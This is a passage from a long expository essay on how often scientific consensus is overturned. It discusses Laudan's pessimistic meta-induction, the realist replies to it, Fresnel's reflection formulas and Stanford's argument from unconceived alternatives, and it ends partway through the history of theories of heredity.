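# How often scientific consensus is overturned, and the pessimistic meta-induction

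## What counts as an overturned consensus

The pessimistic meta-induction is an argument in the philosophy of science. Scientists have abandoned many theories that once worked well, and defenders of the argument conclude that today's successful theories will probably go the same way. An induction is an inference from observed cases to new ones. The prefix "meta" is there because the cases are themselves scientific theories, which scientists reached partly by induction. The argument has three steps:

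1. Many past theories were successful. They gave correct predictions, and the experts of the day accepted them.
2. Later scientists judged most of those theories false, often because the things at their centre, such as an ether filling all of space, do not exist.
3. Today's theories are successful in the same sense, so most of them are probably false too, and later scientists will discard them.

The pessimistic meta-induction is an argument against scientific realism, the view that mature and predictively successful theories are probably at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. "Approximately true" means close enough to the truth that later corrections refine a claim rather than discard it. Anti-realists deny that a theory's success is a good reason to believe its claims about unobservable things, though they can still trust its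 predictions.

Realists rely mainly on the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam's *What Is "Realism"?* (1975) argues that if electrons, curved space-time and DNA do not exist, it is a miracle that theories about them predict so much so accurately. If they do exist, the success is to be expected. Larry Laudan set out the argument in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) in order to attack it. In his version, theories that are approximately true will typically succeed, and so will theories whose central terms refer to real things. Since scientific theories do succeed, they are probably approximately true and their terms probably refer. This inference to the best explanation fails if false theories succeed often enough, so the historical record matters to both sides. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of settings and led to confirmed predictions. He used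 this loose standard because a strict one would leave realists little success to explain.

### From Paris in the 1890s to Putnam

The worry is much older than its name. In the 1890s, French intellectuals argued over the "bankruptcy of science". *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats that quarrel as the first round of the modern debate. Ferdinand Brunetière, who edited the *Revue des Deux Mondes*, had asked in 1889 whether natural selection might soon be forgotten, as Descartes's vortices had been. In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy added the inductive step. He wrote that unless his own century was an exception, later generations would see some of its science the way his contemporaries saw medieval scholasticism. In his more famous attack of 1895, Brunetière made a different complaint, that science had not kept its promise to change the face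 of the world.

The physiologist Charles Richet answered that scientists had promised nothing of the kind, and drew an optimistic induction from the same history. In 1823 two chemists had declared it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood; forty years later others had isolated haemoglobin. But Richet also conceded that science deals only with phenomena and never reaches the inner nature of things, and so he gave up the claims that a realist most wants to keep. The chemist Marcelin Berthelot made much the same concession in 1897.

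The mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré argued that parts of a discarded theory can remain true. He made this argument at a physics congress in Paris in 1900, and the text is available in English as *The Theories of Modern Physics*, a chapter of his book *Science and Hypothesis*. He granted that a layman sees "ruins piled upon ruins", but called the layman's scepticism superficial. Augustin Fresnel had explained light as a motion of the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory replaced that explanation, but physicists kept using Fresnel's equations because they still gave the right answers. Poincaré concluded that the equations express true relations between things, while the things themselves stay hidden. His other example was Sadi Carnot, who reached his principle about heat engines from false hypotheses about heat. Rudolf Clausius later removed the false part, and the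 rest became the second law of thermodynamics.

Ludwig Boltzmann, who defended the atomic theory, thought it arbitrary to trust equations but not the atoms that physicists had assumed in deriving them. Within about a decade, Albert Einstein's and Jean Perrin's work on the jittering of small particles in liquids had persuaded most of the doubters that atoms exist.

Putnam revived the argument and called it a "meta-induction". Philosophers usually cite a 1978 book, but the passage is already in the paper he read in London in February 1976. Putnam wrote that if each generation of scientists found that the previous generation's molecules, genes and electrons did not exist, an induction would eventually become overwhelming: no theoretical term in use fifty years ago referred to anything, so none in use today does either. He did not believe the premise, and he wanted to block the argument. Nothing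 exactly fits Niels Bohr's early description of an electron, but there are particles with the right charge and mass that make up the current in a wire. Putnam held that we should give Bohr the benefit of the doubt and say he was talking about those. We cannot reasonably do the same for phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off.

### The four choices behind a rate

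A reversal rate is the share of accepted claims in some population that experts went on to reject within a stated period. Anyone who computes one must decide what to count, what makes it accepted, what makes it reversed, and how long to wait for a reversal.

Philosophers have counted different units. William Newton-Smith counted whole physical theories. Michael Devitt preferred entities, and asked for the ratio of posited things that exist to those that do not or whose status is unclear. Poincaré's reply works only if one counts laws. Medical researchers count practices, and psychologists count single findings. The choice of unit greatly affects the measured rate of reversal, because a theory contains many claims. If a theory consists of ten independent claims, each with a 5% chance of reversal, the chance that at least one is reversed is about 40%. A critic who counts a theory as overturned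 when any part fails will therefore report a rate of 40% instead of the 5% found by counting claims.

A consensus is agreement by a large majority of the relevant experts that a claim is established, and an official statement is a poor substitute for it. The journalist Charles C. Mann gives a recent example in Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* (2025). In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. Researchers who study airborne particles objected within days, and in December 2021 the agency accepted airborne spread in some places. This is a reversal in under two years if we count the positions of health agencies, but there may never have been a consensus to reverse if the relevant experts include aerosol specialists.

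Whether a change counts as a reversal or a refinement depends partly on how one thinks words refer. Paul Feyerabend, on Hilary Putnam's reading of him, treated the accepted laws about a thing as its definition. On that rule, Bohr's term "electron" referred to nothing once physicists revised the laws, and nearly every large theoretical change is a reversal. The opposite extreme is to let "electricity" mean whatever causes electrical effects. Those effects surely have some cause, so the term can hardly fail to refer, and reversals of this sort become almost impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this as a standard objection to the causal theory of reference, which Putnam and Saul Kripke developed. Under either extreme, the definition settles how common reversals are, regardless of the historical record.

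Writers leave the time window vague more often than any other choice. Putnam wrote "50 (or whatever) years". Newton-Smith considered an induction on which scientists find any theory false within about 200 years, and Ludwig Fahrbach, arguing for stability, looked at the last 50 to 80. These figures can all be consistent. If half of accepted theories fall within 200 years and the risk is the same every year, about 16% fall within 50 years and between 3% and 4% within ten. A reader who wants to know whether a present claim will hold for the next decade needs the ten-year figure, and may be badly misled by the 200-year one. Recent theories have also had less time in which to fail, so a count of those still standing overstates their durability.

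### Newton's gravitation, overthrown and kept

Under Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Physicists relied on this law for more than two centuries. On 6 November 1919, the audience at a crowded Royal Society meeting in London heard the results of an eclipse expedition that had tested Einstein's general theory of relativity by measuring the bending of starlight near the sun. The next day's headline in *The Times*, reproduced in *Einstein and the Revolution in Science*, included the words "Newtonian ideas overthrown".

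Einstein himself disagreed. In a letter to the same newspaper, *What Is the Theory of Relativity?* (1919), he wrote that his theory's principles diverged considerably from Newton's, but the two theories' practical results agreed so nearly that it was difficult to find tests to tell them apart. He named three such tests, and told readers not to suppose that this or any other theory could really supersede Newton's work. He had some reason to be tactful. Five days earlier, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann had written to him that the reports in *The Times* had wounded national feeling, according to the editors' notes to *What Is the Theory of Relativity?* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein.

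Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity nearly agree about Mercury's orbit for a mathematical reason. The orbit slowly rotates, and in Newton's theory the pull of the other planets causes 531 arc-seconds of that rotation per century. About 43 more remained unexplained until Einstein's theory accounted for them. The size of his correction depends on the quantity GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, r the distance from the sun and c the speed of light. At Mercury's distance this is roughly one part in 40 million. When this quantity is tiny and bodies move slowly compared with light, Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's, so physicists call Newton's law a limiting case of Einstein's theory.

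Whether this was a reversal depends on the unit being counted. If the unit is the inverse-square law as a means of calculating orbits, it was a small refinement. If the unit is the account of what gravity is, it was a reversal by any ordinary standard, because physicists replaced a force acting across fixed Euclidean space with a geometry that matter shapes. If the unit is the entity, Putnam held that Newton's "gravitational field" still refers to something real. Philosophers have split accordingly. Timothy Lyons includes Newtonian mechanics in a list of successful but false theories, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the move from Newton to Einstein to illustrate continuity. In December 1919 Alfred Fowler, president of the Royal Astronomical Society, expressed both views, calling the new theory revolutionary and adding that nobody could ever overthrow Newton's achievement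 "in any real sense", according to the notes to *Time, Space, and Gravitation* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein.

Everyone in this dispute has the physics right, but they are counting different things, so a tally that includes many episodes like this one will vary widely with the definition of "overturned". It seems better to count specific claims than whole theories wherever the record allows, since "Newton was overthrown" doesn't specify what physicists dropped and what they still use.

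### A failed study and a failed consensus

Much of the recent alarm about unreliable science concerns whether single findings replicate, which is a separate question from whether a consensus is overturned. Replicating a study means testing its claim again with new data. The largest recent effort in the social sciences is SCORE, a programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). As part of SCORE, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when weighted by paper. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10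 in the new ones.

Most published results never become a consensus. They are one team's report, which other researchers may doubt or may not have read, so this finding does not show that half of what social scientists agree on is wrong. It is also not always clear whether a replication has failed. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria of success to their data, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás examined those criteria numerically in *Evaluation of replication success* (2026) and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often hold too little information for a definite verdict.

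A consensus normally rests on more than one study. The U.S. National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) concludes that confidence comes from many channels of evidence over time, and that the aim is not to establish whether any one study has replicated another. Weather forecasters, for example, cannot repeat past weather, but their six-day forecasts are now as accurate as five-day forecasts were ten years earlier. Having several findings also makes error less likely. If four independent findings each have an even chance of being spurious, and any one of them would establish a claim, the chance that all four are spurious is one in sixteen.

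The independence of the studies matters most, because even a thousand studies can all be wrong together if they share a weakness. *What is replication?* reports that researchers published more than 1,000 articles on 18 hypotheses linking particular genes to depression, and that a large-sample review found no support for any of them. This case lies somewhere between a single finding and a consensus. Where it belongs depends on how many geneticists believed the hypotheses, which we can't tell from the number of articles.

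A consensus can also rest on very little evidence. Until 1956, physicists assumed that the laws of nature are the same for left and right. Two theorists, Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee, then noticed that nobody had checked this for the weak nuclear force, which governs radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's team ran the first test and found the assumption false. Mann considers such episodes typical of young fields with new instruments, and in Scientific American he judges total reversals rare elsewhere, except where the science is under political pressure. He may well be right, but he argues from chosen examples, as Tolstoy did for the opposite view.

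Several bodies of evidence go further, and each makes the four choices in its own way. Philosophers have compiled lists of successful theories that scientists later abandoned, of which Laudan's is the best known, and have searched the historical record for rival theories that nobody had thought of at the time. Others have drawn random samples of theories or measured the growth of the scientific literature. Medical researchers have retested practices already in use. Surveys of scientists measure agreement directly, which the historical lists mostly don't do. Experts in computing and artificial intelligence have made dated predictions and stated beliefs that can be checked against what happened.

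## Lists of successful theories that were abandoned

### Laudan's twelve theories and his ratio

Laudan's 1981 list has twelve entries. Two come from astronomy and mechanics: the crystalline spheres that supposedly carried the planets, and the idea that bodies left alone move in circles. Three come from medicine and biology: the four humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation. The universal flood comes from geology. The other six are theories of heat, burning, electricity and light: phlogiston, caloric (heat as a fluid), heat as a vibration, electrical effluvia (a vapour supposedly streaming from charged bodies), the optical ether and the electromagnetic ether. Laudan held that all twelve theories were once successful and well confirmed, and that central terms in each refer to nothing.

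Laudan wrote that for every highly successful past theory that we still think refers to real things, one could find "half a dozen" once successful theories that we think do not. Taken literally, this means we now think about 86% of successful past theories did not refer to real things. Laudan did not count theories to get this figure. He introduced it with "I daresay", and nine pages earlier he had conceded that a proper test would require a search of the historical record too extensive for his paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a ratio also needs agreed rules for counting theories and failures, and Laudan gave none.

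The entries are not independent either. Laudan himself treated the ethers and "subtle fluids" of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as a single family, and at least three of the twelve belong to it. Physicists of the period repeatedly explained phenomena by positing invisible fluids, so these failures are partly repetitions of the same mistake. Realists have also tried to exclude such cases as immature science. That works for the humours, but Laudan replied that the two ethers come from nineteenth-century mathematical physics, which realists themselves consider mature.

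Laudan's list leaves out one of his better examples, which comes from geology. Until the 1960s most geologists denied that continents move sideways. Laudan considered structural geology a successful science between about 1920 and 1960, even though its practitioners were wrong about many of the basic mechanisms. Continents exist, so nobody can say that the word referred to nothing. The experts had agreed on a false claim about them. This case is much closer to present conditions than the crystalline spheres are, because it concerns one specific claim in a modern science. Alfred Wegener's rival theory, that continents drift, had been strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years and needed major modifications before geologists adopted it.

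### Lists restricted to successful predictions

Realists replied that Laudan's standard for success was too low. Juha Saatsi (2015), in *Historical Inductions, Old and New*, observes that Laudan came to rely mostly on explanatory success, meaning that a theory made sense of what people already knew. That kind of success is easy to achieve, since a physician could explain almost any illness by too much or too little of some humour. In 1985 the philosopher Alan Musgrave wrote that few of the theories on Laudan's list, and arguably none, had any novel predictive success. A novel prediction concerns a result that the theorist did not know about, or at least did not use in building the theory.

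Novelty matters because anyone can design a false theory to fit a known fact, but a false theory is unlikely to fit an unknown one by luck. Mario Alai's *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (2021) gives the extreme case of quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the magnetic strength of the electron so accurately that John Wright put the chance of such agreement from a false theory at about 5 in 100 million. That calculation treats a false theory as a blind guess. The false theories that scientists take seriously are usually much better than that, so the true chance of a lucky match must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

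Musgrave's standard removed most of Laudan's cases from the debate, but phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether remained. Timothy Lyons then looked for false theories that met the new standard and published a list of thirteen in 2002. Peter Vickers's *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2013) gathered twenty cases, some from Lyons and some new. The table gives five of the twenty.

| Theory | Successful prediction | What scientists later rejected |
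|---|---|---|
| Caloric | The speed of sound in air | Heat is a fluid |
| Phlogiston | Heating a calx (a metal's ash) in "inflammable air" restores the metal | Burning bodies release phlogiston |
| Teleomechanism in embryology | Human embryos pass through a stage with gill slits | A vital force steers growth towards a goal |
| Kepler's solar force | The sun spins, in the same direction as the planets travel | A force from the sun pushes the planets along |
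| Dirac's "sea" of particles | The positron, found in 1932 | Positrons are holes in an infinite sea |

The entries vary in quality. The Titius–Bode law of 1764 gives each planet's distance from the sun as 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, on a scale where the earth's distance is 10. Here n is 0 for Venus and goes up by one for each planet after it, skipping one value between Mars and Jupiter. The law placed Uranus within 2% of its true distance before the planet was discovered, but it overshoots Neptune by nearly 30%, so its success with Uranus was probably luck. Immanuel Velikovsky argued in 1950, largely from ancient myths, that Venus had shot out of Jupiter as a comet, nearly struck the earth, and must therefore still be hot. Venus is hot, as he predicted, though most scientists had expected it to be cold because its clouds reflect so much sunlight.

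Vickers responds that Velikovsky's prediction of "hot" was vague, since any temperature above about 50°C would have borne it out. He concludes that predictive success comes in degrees and that belief in a theory should too. This seems right, but it means that no sharp line determines which theories belong on the list. Critics can lengthen it, and realists shorten it, by changing how much success they require. In *Scientific Realism* (2025), Lyons now has a much longer list, running from Thales's idea that water is the source of everything to Willem de Sitter's model of an empty universe, though few realists would accept all of it.

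### How Fresnel derived the right law from an ether

Fresnel's theory of light is on all three lists, and nobody disputes that it was successful. It implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot in the middle. This sounded absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Poincaré cited a different success, the theory's laws for how strongly a surface reflects light. Their derivation is short enough to follow line by line.

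When a beam of light in air strikes a flat piece of glass at an angle a from the perpendicular, part of it reflects at the same angle and the rest enters the glass at a smaller angle b. The angles satisfy sin a / sin b = n, where n is about 1.5 for glass. To work out how much light the glass reflects, Fresnel assumed in 1823 that light is a sideways vibration of an elastic ether. He also assumed that the ether in glass is as stiff as the ether in air but n² times as dense, so waves travel n times more slowly there. For vibrations parallel to the surface, we can write the sizes of the incoming, reflected and transmitted vibrations as 1, R and T.

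1. The ether does not tear at the surface, so it moves by the same amount on both sides: 1 + R = T.
2. The surface neither stores nor destroys energy. The energy a wave delivers depends on the density of the ether, the speed of the wave and the square of its size, which gives cos a × (1 − R²) = n cos b × T².
3. Dividing the second equation by the first leaves cos a × (1 − R) = n cos b × (1 + R).
4. Solving for R, with sin a / sin b in place of n, gives R = −sin(a − b) / sin(a + b).

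The minus sign means that reflection reverses the vibration. When the ether vibrates at right angles to this direction, a similar calculation gives a formula with tangents in place of sines. For light that strikes glass at 60°, the sine formula gives a reflected share of the energy of about 18%, and the tangent formula gives 0.2%. Both formulas are correct, and physicists still use them.

In Maxwell's theory, a light wave consists of an electric field and a magnetic field. At a surface, the part of each field parallel to the surface must be the same on both sides. In the case above, matching the electric fields gives 1 + R = T, where R and T are now field strengths. Matching the magnetic fields gives cos a × (1 − R) = n cos b × T. Together, these equations are equivalent to Fresnel's first and third lines, so his fourth follows as before. Hendrik Lorentz carried out this derivation in 1875.

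Much of Fresnel's theory has no counterpart in modern physics. Laudan pointed out that physicists had made claims about the ether's density, fine structure and compressibility, and that a theory without an ether cannot assign values to any of these. The old theory as a whole is therefore not a limiting case of the new one the way Newton's law of gravitation is a limiting case of Einstein's theory.

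Fresnel derived the correct tangent formula partly by ignoring a condition that his ether, as an elastic solid, had to meet. He matched only the motion along the surface, though an elastic solid would have to match the motion at right angles to the surface as well. In the 1830s George Green worked out how such a solid would behave and got a different formula.

### Believing only the parts that did the work

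This suggests an answer to Laudan. If the ether contributed little to the result, the theory's success was never good evidence for the ether, and scientists' later rejection of it is no reason to distrust the parts of the theory that did contribute. Selective realism is the view that only the parts of a theory that produced its successes deserve belief, and that those parts tend to survive.

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed selective realism separately in the 1990s. Kitcher distinguished a theory's working posits, which scientists use in their explanations, from its presuppositional posits, which apparently have to exist if those explanations are to be true. Psillos asked which claims were essential to deriving a successful prediction. Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that heat is a fluid when he calculated the speed of sound, but Psillos argues that the calculation depended only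 on the fact that sudden compression warms air. In Fresnel's case, a selective realist can keep the claims that light is a transverse wave, that its energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, and that some quantity has the same value on both sides of the surface, all of which are still part of physics.

Structural realism, Poincaré's position that John Worrall revived in 1989, is more cautious. It limits belief to a theory's mathematical structure and observable consequences, which in Fresnel's case means the formula for R. The view appeals because anyone can check whether an equation has survived. But phlogiston chemistry and the theory of humours had few equations to preserve, so the view is little help with many of the theories on Laudan's list.

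Structural realism also has a technical problem. To define "structure", some of its defenders use a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. They replace each theoretical word with a blank and claim only that something fills all the blanks. "Electrons repel each other" becomes "some things stand in some relation to each other". In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman noticed that if a theory gets the observations right and the world contains enough objects, there is always some way of grouping those objects that fills the blanks. Believing in structure, defined this way, therefore adds hardly anything to believing in the observations.

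Selective realists also disagree with each other about the ether. Kitcher argued that when Fresnel wrote "light wave" he often meant light, however it is constituted, and so referred to electromagnetic waves without knowing it. Psillos conceded that the ether played a crucial part in the success of nineteenth-century optics, but argued that the word "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along, since the field carries light, as physicists thought the ether did.

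Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that showing that the terms of abandoned theories referred to real things gives realists nothing worth having. Realists want us to trust current theories' descriptions of things we can't observe. If a word can refer to something real while its users are mistaken about nearly everything except that the thing has certain effects, then the fact that "electron" refers gives us no reason to trust what physicists tell us about electrons. Stanford also found that physicists of the time, including Maxwell, had considered whether the ether could carry light without being a mechanical medium and concluded that it could not. The people who knew the theory best were therefore wrong about which of its parts were essential.

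### The problem of hindsight

Stanford turned this into a general objection in a 2006 book, where he also argued that scientists regularly fail to think of the theories that will replace their own. He argued that we use present science to decide both which parts of a discarded theory were true and which parts produced its success. The two judgments are therefore bound to agree, and their agreement is not evidence that the parts that produce success tend to be true.

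Psillos replied that the two judgments can be separate. In his example, Newton's theory explains 531 arc-seconds per century of the rotation of Mercury's orbit. Newtonian astronomers credited this result to the law of attraction without needing Einstein's theory. Einstein accepted it, so he required his own theory to recover Newton's law. Psillos added that Newton's theory would have been just as successful if nobody had found a replacement.

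The example shows that people can sometimes identify a working part of a theory without knowing what comes next. It is weaker evidence that they can identify which parts will be abandoned. An astronomer in 1850 who listed everything the 531 arc-second figure depended on would have included the inverse-square law, and probably also a force acting instantly across fixed space, because nobody then had another way to understand the law.

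Some realists think Stanford asks too much. Saatsi calls it unjustifiably strict to demand a recipe that Newton's followers could have used to find the parts of his theory that would survive Einstein. Alai accepts that we can never be certain that a hypothesis is essential, either at the time or later, but denies that this harms realism. This may be an adequate defence of realism, since a realist can hold that past theories succeeded because they were partly true without being able to say which parts were true. But it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a particular current claim will last. That person must pick out the durable parts in advance, and the best-informed physicists of the nineteenth century wrongly counted the ether among them.

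### Testing whether an assumption was needed

A selective realist needs a test for essential assumptions that does not consult later science. In 1999 Psillos proposed one with three conditions. An assumption H is essential to a prediction if:

1. H yields the prediction when combined with the other assumptions of the theory;
2. those other assumptions do not yield the prediction without H;
3. no other available assumption could take H's place, where a substitute has to be consistent with the rest, potentially explanatory, and not built from the very data it is supposed to predict.

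Lyons attacked the third condition in 2006. He objected that Psillos did not say whether the substitute must be available when scientists proposed the theory, when they tested it, or at any time since. He also thought the condition irrelevant, because H could contribute to the prediction whether or not a substitute existed. He added that most respected theories in history either clashed with their rivals' background assumptions or drew on the data they were meant to predict, so hardly any would qualify as a substitute and almost any H would count as essential.

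Lyons's alternative is to credit whatever assumptions scientists actually used. Selective realism does badly by that standard, and his favourite example is Kepler. Kepler believed that planets naturally come to rest, so something had to keep pushing them. He thought the sun swept them round with a force that spreads out from it as light does. From these false assumptions he correctly inferred that the sun spins, that it spins in the direction in which the planets travel, and that it turns faster than any planet completes its orbit.

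Vickers and Alai repaired the test by changing the third condition, so that H is essential only if no weaker claim contained in H would have been enough. Alai illustrates this with an imaginary Newton who holds that a demigod lives in every massive body and attracts the demigods in other bodies by the inverse-square law. This theory predicts everything Newton's did, but it contains the inverse-square law, which is enough by itself, so the predictions give us no reason to believe in the demigods. The repair avoids most of Lyons's complaints, because a weaker claim contained in H must be consistent with whatever H was consistent with, and the question of when it became available does not arise.

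The new condition handles some real cases well. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted unknown elements by assuming that atomic weight determines chemical properties, when in fact atomic number does. But his predictions needed only the weaker claim that some quantity roughly proportional to atomic weight determines them, which is true. Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 prediction of fine detail in the spectrum of hydrogen looked like a serious threat to realism when Vickers drew up his list. According to Alai, Vickers has since shown that the true part of Sommerfeld's premises was enough to make the prediction, so cases can also be removed from the lists.

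Kepler's case is harder. Alai replaces the pushing force with the claim that the solar system turns about the centre of the sun "as a coherent but non-rigid disk", held together by some effect of the sun that weakens with distance. He then says that the sun's spin is already implicit in the disk. But the weaker premise yields the prediction because it more or less contains it. If realists may weaken an assumption this far, they will nearly always find something true, but it may not be much of a theory. A reviewer raised a version of this worry, and Alai answered that each new theory adds claims about hidden things even as it drops others, so theoretical knowledge grows overall. Vickers also worries that repeated weakening might leave only mathematical structure, which would turn selective realism into structural realism.

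Alai's version implies that history contains no pair of incompatible assumptions that were both essential to the same risky prediction. He accepts that finding one would refute him, a risk that many philosophers in this debate avoid.

Among critics who have looked for counterexamples, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Florian Boge, who uses cases from nuclear physics, and Dana Tulodziecki, who uses the miasma theory of disease. Nineteenth-century doctors who held that theory blamed epidemics on foul air from rotting matter. They were wrong about cholera, which spreads mainly through contaminated water, but the theory fitted some striking facts. The statistician William Farr found that deaths in London's cholera epidemic of 1848–49 fell steadily with height above the Thames, as one would expect if poisonous air collected by the river. Tulodziecki argues that Vickers and Alai's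 condition cannot account for the miasma theory.

In Farr's case, the obvious weaker claim is that something harmful was more common on low ground. This is true, because low-lying districts tended to have dirtier water, but it leaves out air, decay and everything else that made miasma a theory of disease. It also comes close to repeating what Farr found. A realist could reply that a pattern in death records is less impressive than the bright spot in Fresnel's shadow, and so needs less explanation. That is a fair reply about Farr, but it shows how much the verdict in each case depends on judging which successes are impressive.

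### From a list to a rate

If realists claim that every theory with impressive predictive success is approximately true, one good counterexample refutes the claim, and the lists contain several strong candidates. Lyons thinks this is the right way to use history. He argues deductively that the realist thesis is false because it rules out successful theories that are not approximately true, and such theories exist. This argument does not imply that current theories are false. In an earlier handbook chapter, also called *Scientific Realism* (2016), he reads Laudan's 1981 paper the same way, though he notes that Laudan endorsed the inductive argument in other works. Saatsi agrees that readers have misunderstood the paper. He thinks Laudan was attacking a particular set of arguments for realism, and said so in the paper's last paragraph.

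Few realists need to claim that every successful theory is true. Moti Mizrahi compares success and truth to flying and being a bird: flight is a good sign of a bird even though kiwis cannot fly. Lyons replies that this concession destroys the no-miracles argument, because a realist who accepts that false theories sometimes succeed has accepted the miracles that were supposed to be impossible. This objection seems too strong, since a smoke alarm is still evidence of a fire even if burnt toast occasionally sets it off. The strength of that evidence depends on how common false alarms and fires are.

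These lists cannot show how often successful theories fail. Tulodziecki describes the pessimist's case as the claim that highly successful but wildly false theories are typical of the history of science, which is a claim about proportions. Vickers lists twenty failures, which would be half of all comparably successful theories if there have been forty, but 1% if there have been two thousand. He and Lyons searched for failures, and neither made a matching search for successful theories that lasted, so a longer list may only mean that philosophers have spent more time looking.

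The lists suggest that successful theories continued to be abandoned after science became modern. Laudan's theories all date from before the twentieth century, but Vickers's list includes Niels Bohr's atom of 1913, the steady-state cosmology of the 1950s and 1960s, and a 1960s theory of particle physics that correctly predicted a new particle but held that no particle is elementary. Lyons adds that general relativity and quantum field theory, the most successful theories physicists have, conflict with each other, so at least one of them is not strictly true. These examples don't show how many competing theories from the same decades made equally good predictions and are still accepted.

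## Theories nobody had yet thought of

A realist can answer the lists by pointing out that today's theories are far better than phlogiston or the humours, so they may well last longer. Stanford devised his "new induction", set out most fully in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, to get round this answer. It generalises about theorists rather than theories. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of explanations that their own evidence supported about as well as the ones they accepted, and later scientists thought of those explanations and adopted them. Theories have improved a great deal since then, but Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, finds it much less plausible that today's scientists are more imaginative than the best of their predecessors. If they are not, current theories probably have overlooked rivals too.

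Stanford calls such a rival an unconceived alternative. Earlier philosophers who worried about rival theories mostly invented the rivals themselves, for example by supposing that powerful beings manipulate all our experience. Kitcher's reply to this sort of worry was "give us a rival explanation", and then we can decide whether to take it seriously. Stanford agrees that the invented rivals prove little. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford 2006) is about alternatives that the evidence of the time supported well and that scientists later adopted. If history contains many of these, we have some reason to expect more, even though nobody can yet say what they are.

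### Elimination and the option not on the list

Scientists often choose a theory by elimination. They list the possible explanations, rule out those that fit the evidence badly, and accept the one that remains. In a common variant, inference to the best explanation, they rank the candidates by how well each explains the evidence and conclude that the top one is probably true. Either method can find the true explanation only if it is on the list. If it isn't, scientists will pick the best of what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a "bad lot".

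Suppose a scientist gives explanation A a 50% chance of being true and explanation B 30%, and leaves 20% for a catch-all covering every explanation not listed. An experiment then rules out B. If A and the unlisted explanations predicted the result equally well, A rises to 71% and the catch-all to 29%, so it is now more likely that the true explanation is one nobody has thought of. A scientist who had left out the catch-all would now be certain of A.

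This problem is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that when two hypotheses fit the facts, there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are not equipped to conceive. The physicist Pierre Duhem contrasted physics with geometry, where one of two contradictory theorems must be true. Light might be a swarm of projectiles or a vibration in a medium, he wrote, but "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Physicists now accept a quantum theory of light that fits neither description.

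Mill and Duhem showed that a list of hypotheses could be incomplete. To show that such lists often are, Stanford gives eight sequences of theories, which Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, reproduces:

| Subject | Successive theories |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | Elements; early particle theories; phlogiston; oxygen; atoms |
| Embryos | Preformed miniature organisms; gradual formation of new structures |
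| Heat | Caloric; thermodynamics |
| Electricity and magnetism | Effluvia; an electromagnetic ether; modern electromagnetism |
| Disease | Humours; miasma; contagion; germs |
| Light | Particles; waves; quantum theory |
| Inheritance | Pangenesis; germ-plasm; Mendelian genetics; molecular genetics |
| Species | Fixed species, or Lamarck's transformation; Darwin's evolution |

Five of the eight sequences include a theory that is also on Laudan's list, so the old and new inductions share much of their evidence. Stanford examined only the sequence on inheritance at length.

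### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Charles Darwin published his "provisional hypothesis of pangenesis" in 1868. He proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the eggs and sperm. In the offspring they direct growth or lie dormant for generations. He used this to explain why children resemble their parents, why traits can reappear after skipping generations, why some animals regrow lost limbs, and why offspring seemed to inherit changes that a parent acquired during its life. Though cautious in public, he privately told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if pangenesis was stillborn, it would one day reappear under another name.

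In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's body produces the child's traits through gemmules. Darwin did not consider that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material, as two prints from one negative look alike although neither produced the other. Modern genetics gives this second explanation. According to Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, Darwin failed to see it as a serious option even when his cousin Francis Galton presented a theory of that kind.

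Galton was at first enthusiastic about pangenesis. He reasoned that if gemmules travel in the blood, a transfusion from one rabbit to another should affect the second rabbit's young. It did not, and he gave up the idea that gemmules circulate. In the 1870s he proposed that a fertilised egg contains a stock of germs, which he named the "stirp". He thought that a few germs develop into the body while the rest stay latent, and that with rare exceptions only the latent ones reach the next generation. His evidence was that people pass on ancestral traits they do not show themselves, so they must carry more germs than they use. Pearson quotes him in *Life of Francis Galton* on the "fallacy of reckoning inheritance in the usual way, from parents to offspring".

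Galton divided the germs into those that develop and those that are passed on. This left out the possibility that the same germ could help build the body and also be copied for the next generation.

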